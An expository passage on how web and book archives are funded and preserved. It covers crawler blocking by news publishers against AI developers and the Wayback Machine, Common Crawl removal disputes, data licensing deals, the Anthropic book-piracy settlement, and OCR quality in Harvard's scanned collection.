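Under the endowment formula, a lasting rise in drive prices could roughly double the sum an archive needs. If drives are a third of the cost of storage and their price doubles permanently, C rises by a third. If costs then stay flat for five years before falling by 10% a year again, the archive needs about 12.5 times the new annual cost, or nearly 17 times the old, instead of the 8.5 it had planned on. This is a pessimistic case, because larger drives would keep reducing the power and space each terabyte needs.

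Past warnings about storage costs have proved too pessimistic. In 2012, Rosenthal projected that if data grew by 60% a year, disk density by 20% and budgets by 2%, storing all the accumulated data would cost more than 20 times as much after ten years. The Internet Archive has avoided such an increase. It had about 20,000 drives in 2016 and has just over 28,000 now, because it has collected less data than that growth rate would imply and has moved to bigger drives, which it could do because they were affordable.

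### Why the people who benefit do not pay

Many of an archive's future users have not been born or do not yet know they will need it, so they cannot help pay for it now. Those who could pay today often have little reason to. If one library saves a website and opens the copy to everyone, other libraries can use it without sharing the expense. Economists call such a resource a public good, and markets usually supply too little of it.

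In 2010, a Blue Ribbon Task Force of American and British funders and libraries published *Sustainable Economics for a Digital Planet*, which the University of California, San Diego summarises in *Preserving our digital knowledge base must be a public priority* (2010). The Task Force said that for preservation to last, people must recognise that the material is valuable, decision-makers must have an incentive to keep it, and it must be clear who is responsible. It warned that nobody will preserve material unless someone expresses a demand for access to it.

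The Task Force examined four kinds of material: scholarly publications, research data, commercially owned culture such as films, and web content that many people produce together, such as blogs. The conditions are easiest to meet for the first three, because university libraries want journals, funders can require researchers to keep their data, and a studio can earn money from an old film. A blogging platform has thousands of authors, none of whom can speak for the rest, and its owner earns little from old posts.

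Today's demand therefore has a large influence on what survives. When Typepad closed, a company that serves lawyers rescued the law blogs. Archives can try to correct the balance by deliberately choosing neglected material, but when a reader suggested in 2012 that archives would cope with tight budgets by being more selective, Rosenthal replied that selection is expensive and that the archive has to pay for it at the start. Letting a crawler follow links is cheaper but tends to miss poorly linked sites. Collecting in a small language may need staff who can read it and who know where people publish. Under budget pressure, such work is probably easier to drop than automatic crawling.

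Accounting rules make long-term planning harder. Rosenthal and colleagues note that most university libraries work on annual budgets, cannot carry money over, and cannot borrow to buy equipment. Such a library can't build up an endowment or buy more expensive equipment that would save money over five years. If it rents storage, it can lose the data when a single year's budget falls short.

The Task Force recommended changing copyright law to permit preservation, and giving private companies incentives or obligations to preserve material for the public. One of its proposals was a handoff requirement, under which Yahoo might have had to offer the public archives of Yahoo Groups to a library before deleting them. Legal deposit gives some national libraries the right to make their own copies without putting the cost on the platform. AI developers now pay some owners for text, which creates new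 demand, but mainly for text useful to current models.

### Who pays for the main archives

The Internet Archive's annual revenue is about $27 million, according to *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026), and Rosenthal gives its budget as $25–30 million a year. The Archive spends this on staff, buildings, equipment and lawyers, and relies heavily on donors. It saves money by owning its hardware, using open-source software and cooling its San Francisco machine rooms with outside air. Preserving much of the web's history therefore depends on one charity raising about the same amount every year.

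Common Crawl costs much less to run, since it keeps no images and has a small staff. For most of its history, founder Gil Elbaz's family foundation paid nearly all the costs. In 2023 it began taking donations from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A single main donor can keep a project going for years without market demand, but the project could lose most of its funding if that donor changes its mind.

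National libraries depend mainly on government money. Their web archives need little disk space. One copy of the French national library's 2.3 petabytes would fit on 115 drives of 20 terabytes, which would cost about $63,000 at Kretzschmar's November 2026 price. Even with power, spare copies and regular drive replacement included, most of the cost of such an archive is likely to be staff who run the crawls, maintain the software and help readers. Staff cuts would therefore threaten it more than disk prices do.

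In the United States, government support has become less reliable. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the main federal funder of American libraries, to shrink to the minimum the law requires. The next month, the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than a thousand grants, including one to the Internet Archive. Federal judges ruled against parts of both actions later that year. The Archive's grant was a small part of its total revenue, but a local library or university project that runs on one federal grant may have to stop collecting while it waits for a court ruling.

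Lawsuits draw on the same funds as preservation. The Internet Archive spent four years in litigation with large book publishers over a programme that lent digitised books freely during the pandemic. Record companies also sued it over the Great 78 Project, which digitises 78 rpm records. Neither case was about the Wayback Machine, but the Archive has no separate budget to protect its web collection from legal costs.

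AI crawlers add to the cost of access, the smallest cost in Rosenthal's rule of thumb. The best figures come from Wikimedia. Fines Schlumberger reports that the bandwidth used by Wikimedia Commons, its library of images and other media, has grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers collecting training data. Bots make up 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

People mostly read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of these on servers near readers, where they cost little to deliver. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone opens, which have to come from the central servers. On these figures, a page view by a bot is about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as one by a person.

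This problem is probably worse for libraries and small archives. Most of what they hold is rarely read, so keeping copies of popular pages would save them little, and they have fewer servers to absorb a sudden load. They can pay for more capacity from the same budget that pays for collecting, or block the crawlers. Blocking saves money but can keep their text out of the training corpora.

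## Paywalls, crawler blocks and the closing of news archives

Small libraries block crawlers mainly to keep their servers running, while news publishers block them because AI developers have trained models on their articles without permission or payment. Some of the methods publishers use also shut out web archives.

### How sites keep crawlers out

Robots.txt is the weakest barrier, because it works only on crawlers whose operators choose to obey it. It can name individual crawlers, so a newspaper can bar OpenAI's GPTBot and still admit Google's search crawler and the Internet Archive. Many sites do not make such distinctions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, requested the file from the million most-visited websites in September 2025 and found one on 55.6% of them. Of these files, 64.1% had only general rules for all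 crawlers. A ban on all crawlers keeps out web archives that obey robots.txt along with the AI developers that do.

The best-known AI companies mostly obey robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed it. By contrast, *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a 2025 report on libraries and museums, concludes that AI scraping bots largely ignore it. Both findings can be true, because those companies' crawlers identify their owners and many scrapers do not. A site that blocks GPTBot may still admit ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it. If a company trained on its users' conversations, the page's text could enter its training data that way.

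A network-level block works without the crawler's cooperation because the site's server or firewall refuses requests from certain internet addresses, countries or programs. Some scrapers can still get through by disguising themselves or moving to new addresses, but an archive that gives its crawler's real name is easy to shut out completely.

A paywall's strength depends on whether the server or the reader's browser enforces it. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and use a script in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers, so a crawler that does not run scripts saves the full text. Other sites send the article only to subscribers who have logged in, so neither AI developers nor archives can copy it without a subscription.

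| Barrier | Effect on AI crawlers | Effect on web archives |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Stops those that obey | Stops those that obey, if the file names them or bars everyone |
| Network-level block | Stops those the site can identify | Stops any archive the site chooses to refuse |
| Paywall in the browser | Stops few, since the text arrives anyway | Stops few, though the saved page may not display properly |
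| Login, or paywall on the server | Stops nearly all | Stops nearly all |

Publishers can combine paywalls with crawler blocks. The Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to copy its paywalled stories, including the Internet Archive's. Most of its stories are paywalled, so usually only the free ones reach the Wayback Machine, according to the Nieman Lab report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

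If a publisher lets a public archive copy its articles, barriers on the publisher's own site can't reliably keep those articles out of AI training. The publisher then depends on the archive to keep AI developers away from the copies.

### Which sites bar AI crawlers

OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot would follow robots.txt, and sites then began to block it by name. By September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites had blocked it completely. Of the same million, 9.5% had completely blocked Common Crawl's CCBot, 9.1% Anthropic's crawler and 4.0% Google's search crawler. Popular sites blocked more often, with 25.2% of the top thousand barring GPTBot. PPC Land cited an earlier count of 35.7% for August 2024, but the two counts probably used different site lists and rules, so the difference is not evidence that blocking has declined.

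Blocking also varied widely by subject. Only 4.0% of shopping sites barred GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and more than 14% of news and politics sites.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for factual reporting and political leaning. Of these, 34.2% barred GPTBot. The share was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% among those rated mixed and 3.7% among those rated low. Among politically neutral outlets, 58.0% barred it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets.

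These figures rely on one organisation's ratings and count a small site as much as a national newspaper. The gaps are still very wide, plausibly because outlets with many reporters and paying readers have more to lose from unpaid copying. The GPTBot figure also misses some outlets that object to unpaid copying. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, whose owners had licensing deals with OpenAI, admitted its crawlers and barred others.

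A separate test replaced the accuracy ratings with scores from earlier research, which had linked Twitter accounts to US voter records and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them. Among about 15,200 sites, 18.5% of those with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. In September 2022, before the AI blocks began, sites with balanced and one-sided audiences had blocked Common Crawl at nearly the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%.

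### What has happened to news in training text

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English selection from Common Crawl made by the AI company Hugging Face, to see whether the blocks had changed what models learn from. The share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Both releases exceeded 170 billion tokens, and at that size the fall would be from about 780 million tokens to about 440 million.

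The drop is consistent with the blocking figures but does not prove that blocking caused it, and the researchers do not infer causation. GPTBot did not exist for more than three of the five years. Common Crawl could also have changed which sites it visited, and some outlets could have closed or moved behind logins. Comparing releases from just before and just after August 2023 would be a better test. The figures on news outlets are also for GPTBot, while FineWeb depends on CCBot. The pattern for CCBot was similar, however, in the test based on audiences.

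Text from strongly partisan sites grew over the same period, but the paper's figures differ too much to establish by how much. By audience, these sites' share of FineWeb rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, a relative increase of 12%. Elsewhere the paper gives increases of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right between the periods before and after 2023.

The researchers also found that "transgender" appeared in the same sentence as "children", "women" and "school" more often in right-leaning text than in text from balanced sites, while left-leaning text more often paired it with "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights". A corpus with a smaller share of moderate news would contain relatively more of both patterns. The researchers did not train models on the two mixtures, so the study cannot show how much the models' answers would differ.

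Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the loss of careful publishers had lowered the general quality of the text. They sampled 10,000 passages from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the model that Hugging Face uses to select educational text. The share of tokens that passed its threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so by this measure quality did not fall. But the score reflects how closely a passage resembles teaching material, so it could easily miss a loss of news. A clear explanation of how courts work can score well, while a report of what a local court decided last week may not.

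Sites can also restrict the use of their text through their terms of service. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier work on C4, Google's filtered selection from Common Crawl, which found that robots.txt restricted 5% of the text. The figure was 45% when the same work took account of terms of service. Crawlers do not normally read those terms, so the terms affect what a developer may lawfully use more than what it can collect.

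### What older copies still contain

As with the German academic sites, crawls made before a block still contain the text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 addresses on popular sites from each release since 2015 of FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb, and checked whether robots.txt still allowed Common Crawl to fetch them. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from addresses that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025.

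A developer who uses the old releases therefore still gets this text, but one who started a new crawl and obeyed robots.txt would lose about a fifth of it. Common Crawl's old files are free to everyone, so they give established companies little advantage. Those companies gain more where they hold private crawls of sites that have since closed, or have bought access to new articles.

Old copies also contain nothing published after they were made. A model trained on open crawls could learn about events before 2023 partly from newspapers that have since barred crawlers, but about later events mostly from sites that have not. Adding more old text would not supply the missing later coverage.

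### Paywalled articles in Common Crawl

In November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who had searched Common Crawl's files for news articles. According to PPC Land's summary, he found millions of paywalled articles from publishers including the New York Times, The Economist, the Los Angeles Times and The Atlantic itself. Many of these sites hide the text with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler never runs that script.

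Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that the crawler goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or uses any method designed to evade restrictions. The two accounts are factually compatible, because the crawler takes only what the server sends to any visitor, and on these sites that includes the article. The dispute is over whether a publisher that sends text this way has made it public.

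Reisner also charged that Common Crawl had misled publishers who asked it to remove their articles. The New York Times asked in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, asked in July 2024. In December Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance that about half of its members' content had been removed from the archive. Common Crawl told other publishers that 50%, 70% and then 80% had been removed. Reisner still found large numbers of these articles in the files, and saw no sign in the file dates that anyone had altered their contents since 2016.

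Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for the Times in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. Reisner found the same problem with more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its articles were gone.

Skrenta says the archive's file format does not allow Common Crawl to edit published files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the old files unchanged, keeps the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public tools. He says the search tool is for finding pages and was never meant to confirm removals, and that nobody at Common Crawl claimed the removal process was instant or complete.

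This explains the articles Reisner found but is hard to reconcile with the percentages. If Common Crawl cannot delete anything from its files, it cannot have removed half of a publisher's content. Reisner asked Skrenta where the figures came from and got no answer.

In practice a removal request works much like a crawler block, and such requests may explain part of the fall in highly rated news in FineWeb. Developers can still download the old articles in bulk, but publishers cannot find them with the search tool. In 2024 Baack suggested that Common Crawl require users to credit it, which would help publishers learn which models were trained on their articles. Skrenta later told Reisner he had no plans to do so, because policing how people use the data was not Common Crawl's job.

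### How news sites came to block the Wayback Machine

The Internet Archive used to let site owners opt out through robots.txt, and it was still publishing instructions for doing so in 2015. The Washington Post was among the news sites that barred ia_archiver, a crawler that belonged to Alexa. Alexa, a web traffic company, gave the Archive more than three petabytes of copied pages between 1996 and 2020. According to The Intercept (2023), the Archive announced in 2017 that it intended to stop following robots.txt.

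The recent wave of blocks began in August 2025, when Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine, citing the risk that AI companies would copy Reddit posts from it. The New York Times followed in late 2025 with what Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. The Times went beyond robots.txt, using technical measures to block the Archive's crawler.

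Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, first reported the wider pattern on 28 January 2026. Its reporters checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites, most of them American, and found that 241 barred at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. All but one of the 241 also barred Common Crawl. About 80% of the 241 belonged to USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, which owns more than 200 local papers.

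On 20 May, Deck and Tameez (2026) published their second count, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, which lists 382 sites in ten countries. Of these, 342 are local outlets, and many belong to five of the seven largest owners of American local newspapers.

The two counts cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because for the second the reporters checked more sites themselves and added the Archive's Heritrix crawler to the names they searched for. Some of the 141 additional sites came from the original list, and others came from the extra checks. Both counts include a crawler name that Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use. The reporters included it because publishers block it, believing that the Wayback Machine uses it.

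WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites an analysis by the company Originality AI, which found that 23 major news sites were blocking ia_archiverbot, a crawler that Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use either. These lists are good evidence of what publishers want but weaker evidence of what the Archive has stopped collecting, since it may ignore a robots.txt file or use a crawler that the file does not name. The Times's block does not have this ambiguity.

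### The publishers' reasons

A Times spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the newspaper objects to the Wayback Machine because it gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies, without authorisation. MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* repeats these remarks. Another spokesperson said that AI companies are using the archived copies, in breach of copyright, to compete with the newspaper. The Times is already suing OpenAI, and publicly readable archives give AI developers another way to get its articles.

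The Guardian acted after its server logs showed that the Archive often crawled its site. Robert Hahn, its head of business affairs and licensing, was most worried about the Archive's API, which programs use to request its data. He thought AI companies would look there first because the data is well organised. He considered the Wayback Machine less risky.

Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" in a video explaining why his magazine blocks it. He feared that anything stored there would reach the big AI companies and everyone building a smaller AI product. The Baltimore Banner worries that chatbots would cite archived copies when they should credit the newspaper, according to Hackaday (2026).

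Most of these reasons are financial. Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund that owns two of the newspaper chains in the May count, ran an editorial in more than 60 of its dailies in July 2025 demanding that AI companies get permission and pay fairly. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Nieman Lab that protecting intellectual property matters more to publishers as their profit margins shrink. She sees this as the latest round of a much older dispute between publishers and an archive that believes information should be free.

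### The replies from the Archive and EFF

Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the publishers' concerns were understandable but unfounded. He wrote that the Wayback Machine is for human readers, and that its staff limit how fast anyone can request pages, filter traffic and respond to new patterns of scraping. The Archive also works with the network company Cloudflare to monitor bots, and its terms of use allow use only for scholarship and research. Graham acknowledged that these systems could improve and said he was working with publishers on them. He has described the Wayback Machine as "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies.

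The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, replies partly on legal grounds (EFF, 2026). American courts have held that copying whole books to build a searchable index is fair use, which needs no permission. EFF argues that the same principle covers the Archive, and would do so even if courts restricted AI training. It also sees a strong case that training itself is fair use. The comparison with search is looser than EFF suggests. Google's book search showed readers short extracts from books in copyright, whereas the Wayback Machine displays whole articles, which is what the Times complains about.

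EFF also argues that the Archive protects the historical record. Publishers edit and remove stories after publication, sometimes without telling readers, and an archived copy may be the only evidence of the original. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles at the Archive, in 249 languages. EFF concludes that publishers should pursue AI companies in court and leave archivists alone.

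Graham also fears that archives will become biased against quality journalism if trusted publications stay out. The blocking figures for GPTBot lend this some support, though nobody has yet compared the accuracy ratings of sites that block the Wayback Machine and sites that do not. More than 200 journalists have signed a letter supporting the Archive, and Graham (2026) thanked them in *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine*.

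### Whether AI companies have taken news from the Archive

No news publisher has produced evidence that an AI company copied its articles from the Wayback Machine. According to the Internet Archive's own help page on the dispute, Nieman Lab reporter Andrew Deck said that many publishers had blocked the Archive as a precaution and that none could identify a particular company. The main exception is the Times, which claims that AI companies are using the copies but has not published proof.

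There is better evidence that AI companies have used other material at the Archive. In May 2023, someone using 64 machines rented from Amazon sent tens of thousands of requests a second for text files made from scanned documents. The Archive's website went down for about an hour (The Desk, 2023). Graham later told Nieman Lab that an AI company was responsible, and that it had apologised, stopped and made a donation. The same year, the Washington Post found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training datasets. The Archive holds books and many other documents as well as web pages, so neither case shows that anyone took news.

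The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, since the large developers do not publish lists of the sites they copied. The Archive's rules were also permissive for a long time. As of 12 January 2026, its robots.txt file barred no AI crawler and invited visitors to crawl its files responsibly, according to a Nieman Lab passage that a reader quoted on Techdirt. Rate limits slow copying, but a scraper that spreads its requests over many addresses could still collect a good deal over time.

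Blocking the Archive's crawler also does nothing to prevent copying of older articles already in the Wayback Machine. The Guardian's approach fits its concern more closely. It still admits the crawler, but the Archive leaves the newspaper's articles out of its API and filters them from the public Wayback Machine. The Archive keeps the copies and could open them later, but for now readers cannot easily use them to check whether a story has changed.

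### Local news and the position now

Local papers' stories may be the most at risk of disappearing, because fewer other people are likely to have copied them. If a paper that bars both the Internet Archive and Common Crawl later shuts down, its articles from after the block may survive only in the owner's files or in a commercial database. B.J. Mendelson, who edits The Monroe Gazette in New York State, relies on archived stories from local outlets that have closed or barely function.

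Publishers do not always have complete archives of their own work. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the Times thanking him for the Wayback Machine because it had Times material that the newspaper could not find in its own archives. In 2026, USA Today's reporters used the Wayback Machine to trace changes in US immigration detention statistics while their parent company was blocking it from archiving their work.

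The Internet Archive began teaching 33 news outlets how to preserve their own work in December 2025, together with the Poynter Institute and Investigative Reporters and Editors, two organisations that train journalists. The programme aims to reach 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

Publishers have also turned to collective bargaining. In October 2026 the Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that is drawing up standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). If the large AI companies accepted agreed terms, publishers could have less reason to block the Archive. But small developers who stayed outside the agreement could still copy news from a public archive,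 and that risk was part of Thompson's reason for blocking the Archive from The Atlantic.

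## The market for archives as training data

Many publishers that block crawlers also want to sell their articles to the companies they are blocking. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) reports that technology companies now want publishers' back catalogues as training data. This demand could in principle pay for preservation that nobody else has a reason to fund. So far, most of the publicly reported money has gone to the owners of large collections, and very little to organisations that keep copies of other people's writing.

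### What an owner sells

An archive owner can license its back files (everything it has already published), a supply of new text, or both. A developer that has copied the back files has little reason to pay for them again unless its licence expires. New text can bring in money every year, because models need it to learn about recent events.

Several developers can use the same text at once, so an owner can sell it more than once. The two biggest buyers of Reddit's data are Google and OpenAI, according to The Motley Fool's *Reddit's Data Licensing Revenue Grew 24% to $43 Million*. A developer that wanted sole use would have to pay enough to cover the owner's lost sales. A shared licence loses value if anyone can download the text for free, so the owner has a reason to block free downloads. Licences can also limit what a developer does with the text. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild, which represents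 American writers, suggests in WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that an author could permit training on a book but restrict how it appears in a chatbot's answers.

The age of a text can raise or lower its price. Nobody has to pay for a novel from 1880, because its copyright has expired, and many old web pages are in Common Crawl's free files. But developers will pay for older writing that they can't find online. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives wanted such books to teach Claude to write well instead of imitating "low quality internet speak".

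Owners of small archives are at a disadvantage because a contract for a hundred articles can take nearly as much work as one for a hundred million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Owners of archives in languages with little digital text are probably at a similar disadvantage. A page in one of these languages may improve a model more than another page of English, but the whole collection is small and few paying customers would notice the improvement. Developers can also buy permission only from someone entitled to give it, which is difficult when a newspaper has closed and its rights have passed to creditors or heirs.

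### Reddit's licences

Developers and publishers usually keep their prices private. Reddit, however, had to describe its contracts before it went public, and 404 Media reports that, according to the filing, they were worth at least $203 million over two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying $60 million a year. If the $203 million includes Google's contract, Google accounted for between 59% and 89% of the yearly total, depending on whether the money was spread over two years or three.

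In the second quarter of 2026, Reddit had revenue of $805 million, including $762 million from advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The remaining $43 million is an upper limit on revenue from data licences, which are only part of what Reddit calls "other revenue". The Motley Fool attributes the full $43 million to licences in its headline. With 130.3 million daily users, Reddit earned at most 33 cents per daily user from licences that quarter and $5.85 from advertising.

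Reddit's licence income could stop, since buyers may not renew and the company is in a dispute with Google. The contracts pay Reddit, although its users wrote the posts.

### The settlement over pirated books

Three American authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In 2021 and 2022 the company had downloaded at least five million pirated copies of books from Library Genesis, at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror and 196,640 from Books3. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use did not excuse keeping pirated books in a permanent library. He set a trial for that December, but the two sides settled for $1.5 billion before it began.

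The agreement covers 482,460 works, and authors or publishers claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) repeats a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan. Fees, expenses, a reserve for administration and small awards to the three authors come to $122.5 million, so

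$1,500 million − $122.5 million = $1,377.5 million

$1,377.5 million ÷ 440,490 claimed works = about $3,127 per work

Interest will add a little to this. The first instalment, $2,203.56 per work or about 70% of the total, was due in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Milan has confirmed that she received hers (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, which obliges it to pay the last $450 million into the settlement fund by about 19 December. Where claimants disagree about how to split the money for a work, the administrators are holding back payment until later rounds, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The first payments went ahead despite appeals by two groups of lawyers over fees and by one author over the exclusion of some books, among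 other complaints.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement compensates authors and publishers for past copying and does not give the company a licence to their works. They gave up only their claims over how Anthropic acquired and copied the works up to 25 August 2025, and can still sue over later conduct or Claude's output. Anthropic must destroy the files from the two larger collections, and has stated that no part of either was in the training data for any model it released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

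The amount also reflects the risks of a trial. US law sets damages at $750 or more per work for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. For 482,460 works, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion. Martínez-Olguín noted that a verdict of many billions could have put the authors' payment at risk, because courts have limited very large awards of this kind.

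### Rough prices per million words

The table turns these payments, and the cost of buying and scanning used books, into prices per million words.

| Payment | Amount | Assumed length | Per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* settlement | $3,127 per work | 100,000 words per book | about $31,000 |
| Buying and scanning used books | about $10 per book | 100,000 words per book | about $100 |
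| Reddit licences, one quarter of 2026 | at most $43 million | 119 billion new words | about $360 |

If the books in the settlement were as long as the average volume in the Harvard collection (perhaps 185,000 words), the first figure would fall to about $17,000.

The $10 per book is a guess within a wide range. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, according to the Washington Post article quoted by Price (2026) in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. Any cost between $2 and $50 per book is consistent with that. Harici reports that the exact number of books and the total cost are blacked out in the court documents.

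The Reddit calculation assumes that the average daily user writes ten words a day, since most people only read. At that rate, 130.3 million people would write 119 billion words in 91 days. The price would be about $1,800 per million words if they wrote two words a day, and $73 if they wrote fifty. The $43 million is the total from all buyers, so each pays less than the price in the table, and some of the money presumably pays for older posts.

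The uncertainties are large, but the settlement price is about 300 times the cost of a scanned used book. A company that can legally buy and scan a book has little reason to pay its publisher thousands of dollars for a licence. This limits what copyright owners can charge for books that are easy to find second-hand, but not for forum posts or unpublished files, which developers cannot buy in a shop.

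### From shelf to text

Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, in February 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought print books, many of them used, in batches of tens of thousands from sellers including Better World Books and the British company World of Books.

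Contractors cut off the books' spines with a hydraulic machine, trimmed the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turned the scans into text. One project proposal called for a contractor that could scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months. The upper figure is about 11,000 books a day, and the total is twice the number of volumes Harvard has from its whole partnership with Google.

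Anthropic's engineers then chose which books to train on, using criteria such as language, subject and whether the author was famous. The two training mixes known to include scanned books each used only a fraction of them. Software removed headers, footers and page numbers from the chosen books and converted the text into tokens. Alsup found that Anthropic came to value books above all for good writing of the kind "an editor would approve of". That favours authors who had a professional publisher.

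Alsup ruled on the purchased books in the same order. He held that training on them was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the text to a very different purpose. He held that scanning them was fair use because Anthropic had replaced each paper book with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search, without adding a copy or passing any on. The scanning ruling depends partly on Anthropic having destroyed the paper books, so a company that kept both the book and the scan, or opened the scans to readers, could not rely on it in the same way. The decision comes from a single trial court, and its ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued.

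### Recognition errors

OCR makes more mistakes with some books than others. Eighteenth-century English printers used a long *s* that resembles an *f*, so software may read "same" as "fame". Faded ink, narrow columns and words broken at the end of a line also cause errors. Software needs many examples of a script to read it well, and developers have had far more reason to collect examples of the Latin alphabet than of most other scripts.

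*Institutional Books 1.0* compares two measures of text quality for Harvard's volumes. Google's own score averages 88.4 and that of OCRoscope, an open-source tool, averages 88.2, with a wide spread around both. Neither score is the percentage of letters read correctly. OCRoscope checks whether each passage resembles real text, using a language detector that supports only 80 languages, while Harvard's volumes are in about 250. A low score for a book in an unsupported language may mean that the scan is poor or that the detector doesn't know the language. The two scores differ by about ten points for books from the eighteenth century and for those from the twentieth, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

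Neither average shows how well the software read Russian, Greek and Hebrew, which together make up 4.5% of the tokens. That share is uncertain because token counts vary between models. The same Harvard text is 248 billion tokens for one model and 312 billion for another.

### What Harvard's shelves contain

Harvard's library is an example of how much a large research library can supply when its paper survives, with about a million scanned volumes retrieved from Google. It began scanning with Google in 2006, but almost two decades later it still had to retrieve the files with a purpose-built program. Google first had to convert most of them into a downloadable format, which helped stretch the job to at least 15 days. About 71,000 of the 1,075,899 listed volumes never arrived, possibly because nobody had scanned them.

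Harvard's records give a usable date for 729,604 volumes. Of these, 89% come from between 1820 and 1920, and more than half from between 1880 and 1910. The languages are also concentrated:

| Language | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 43.8 |
| German | 17.3 |
| French | 14.0 |
| Italian | 4.0 |
| Latin | 3.2 |
| Spanish | 2.2 |
| Russian | 2.1 |
| Greek | 1.5 |
| Dutch | 1.2 |
| Hebrew | 1.0 |

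These ten languages supply 90% of the text. Latin supplies more than Spanish, and Chinese, Arabic and Hindi are not on the list. The collection reflects what Harvard's librarians bought and what Google scanned, so it is a poor guide to what people in other parts of the world were writing in those years.

The subjects are uneven too. A classifier the researchers trained to sort volumes by Library of Congress subject headings assigned 29,356 volumes to the history of the Americas and 7,839 to the history of all other continents combined. The researchers warn that the books include racism and colonial attitudes. A model would therefore learn about many colonised peoples mostly from outsiders' accounts.

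The collection could still help some languages that have little text online. The researchers detected at least a million tokens in each of 230 languages, and cite earlier work showing that a few million tokens can make a real difference to a model. Automatic detection makes mistakes, especially with rare languages, so some of those totals will be wrong. Harvard initially limited the text to non-commercial use, and asked users for their contact details.

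### Does the money pay for preservation?

An owner that can sell its back files has a reason to digitise and keep them. Yahoo deleted Answers in 2021, when forum text had no obvious buyer, but a company in the same position now could probably find one. AI companies have also donated money to Common Crawl, and Microsoft and OpenAI have donated to the Harvard project.

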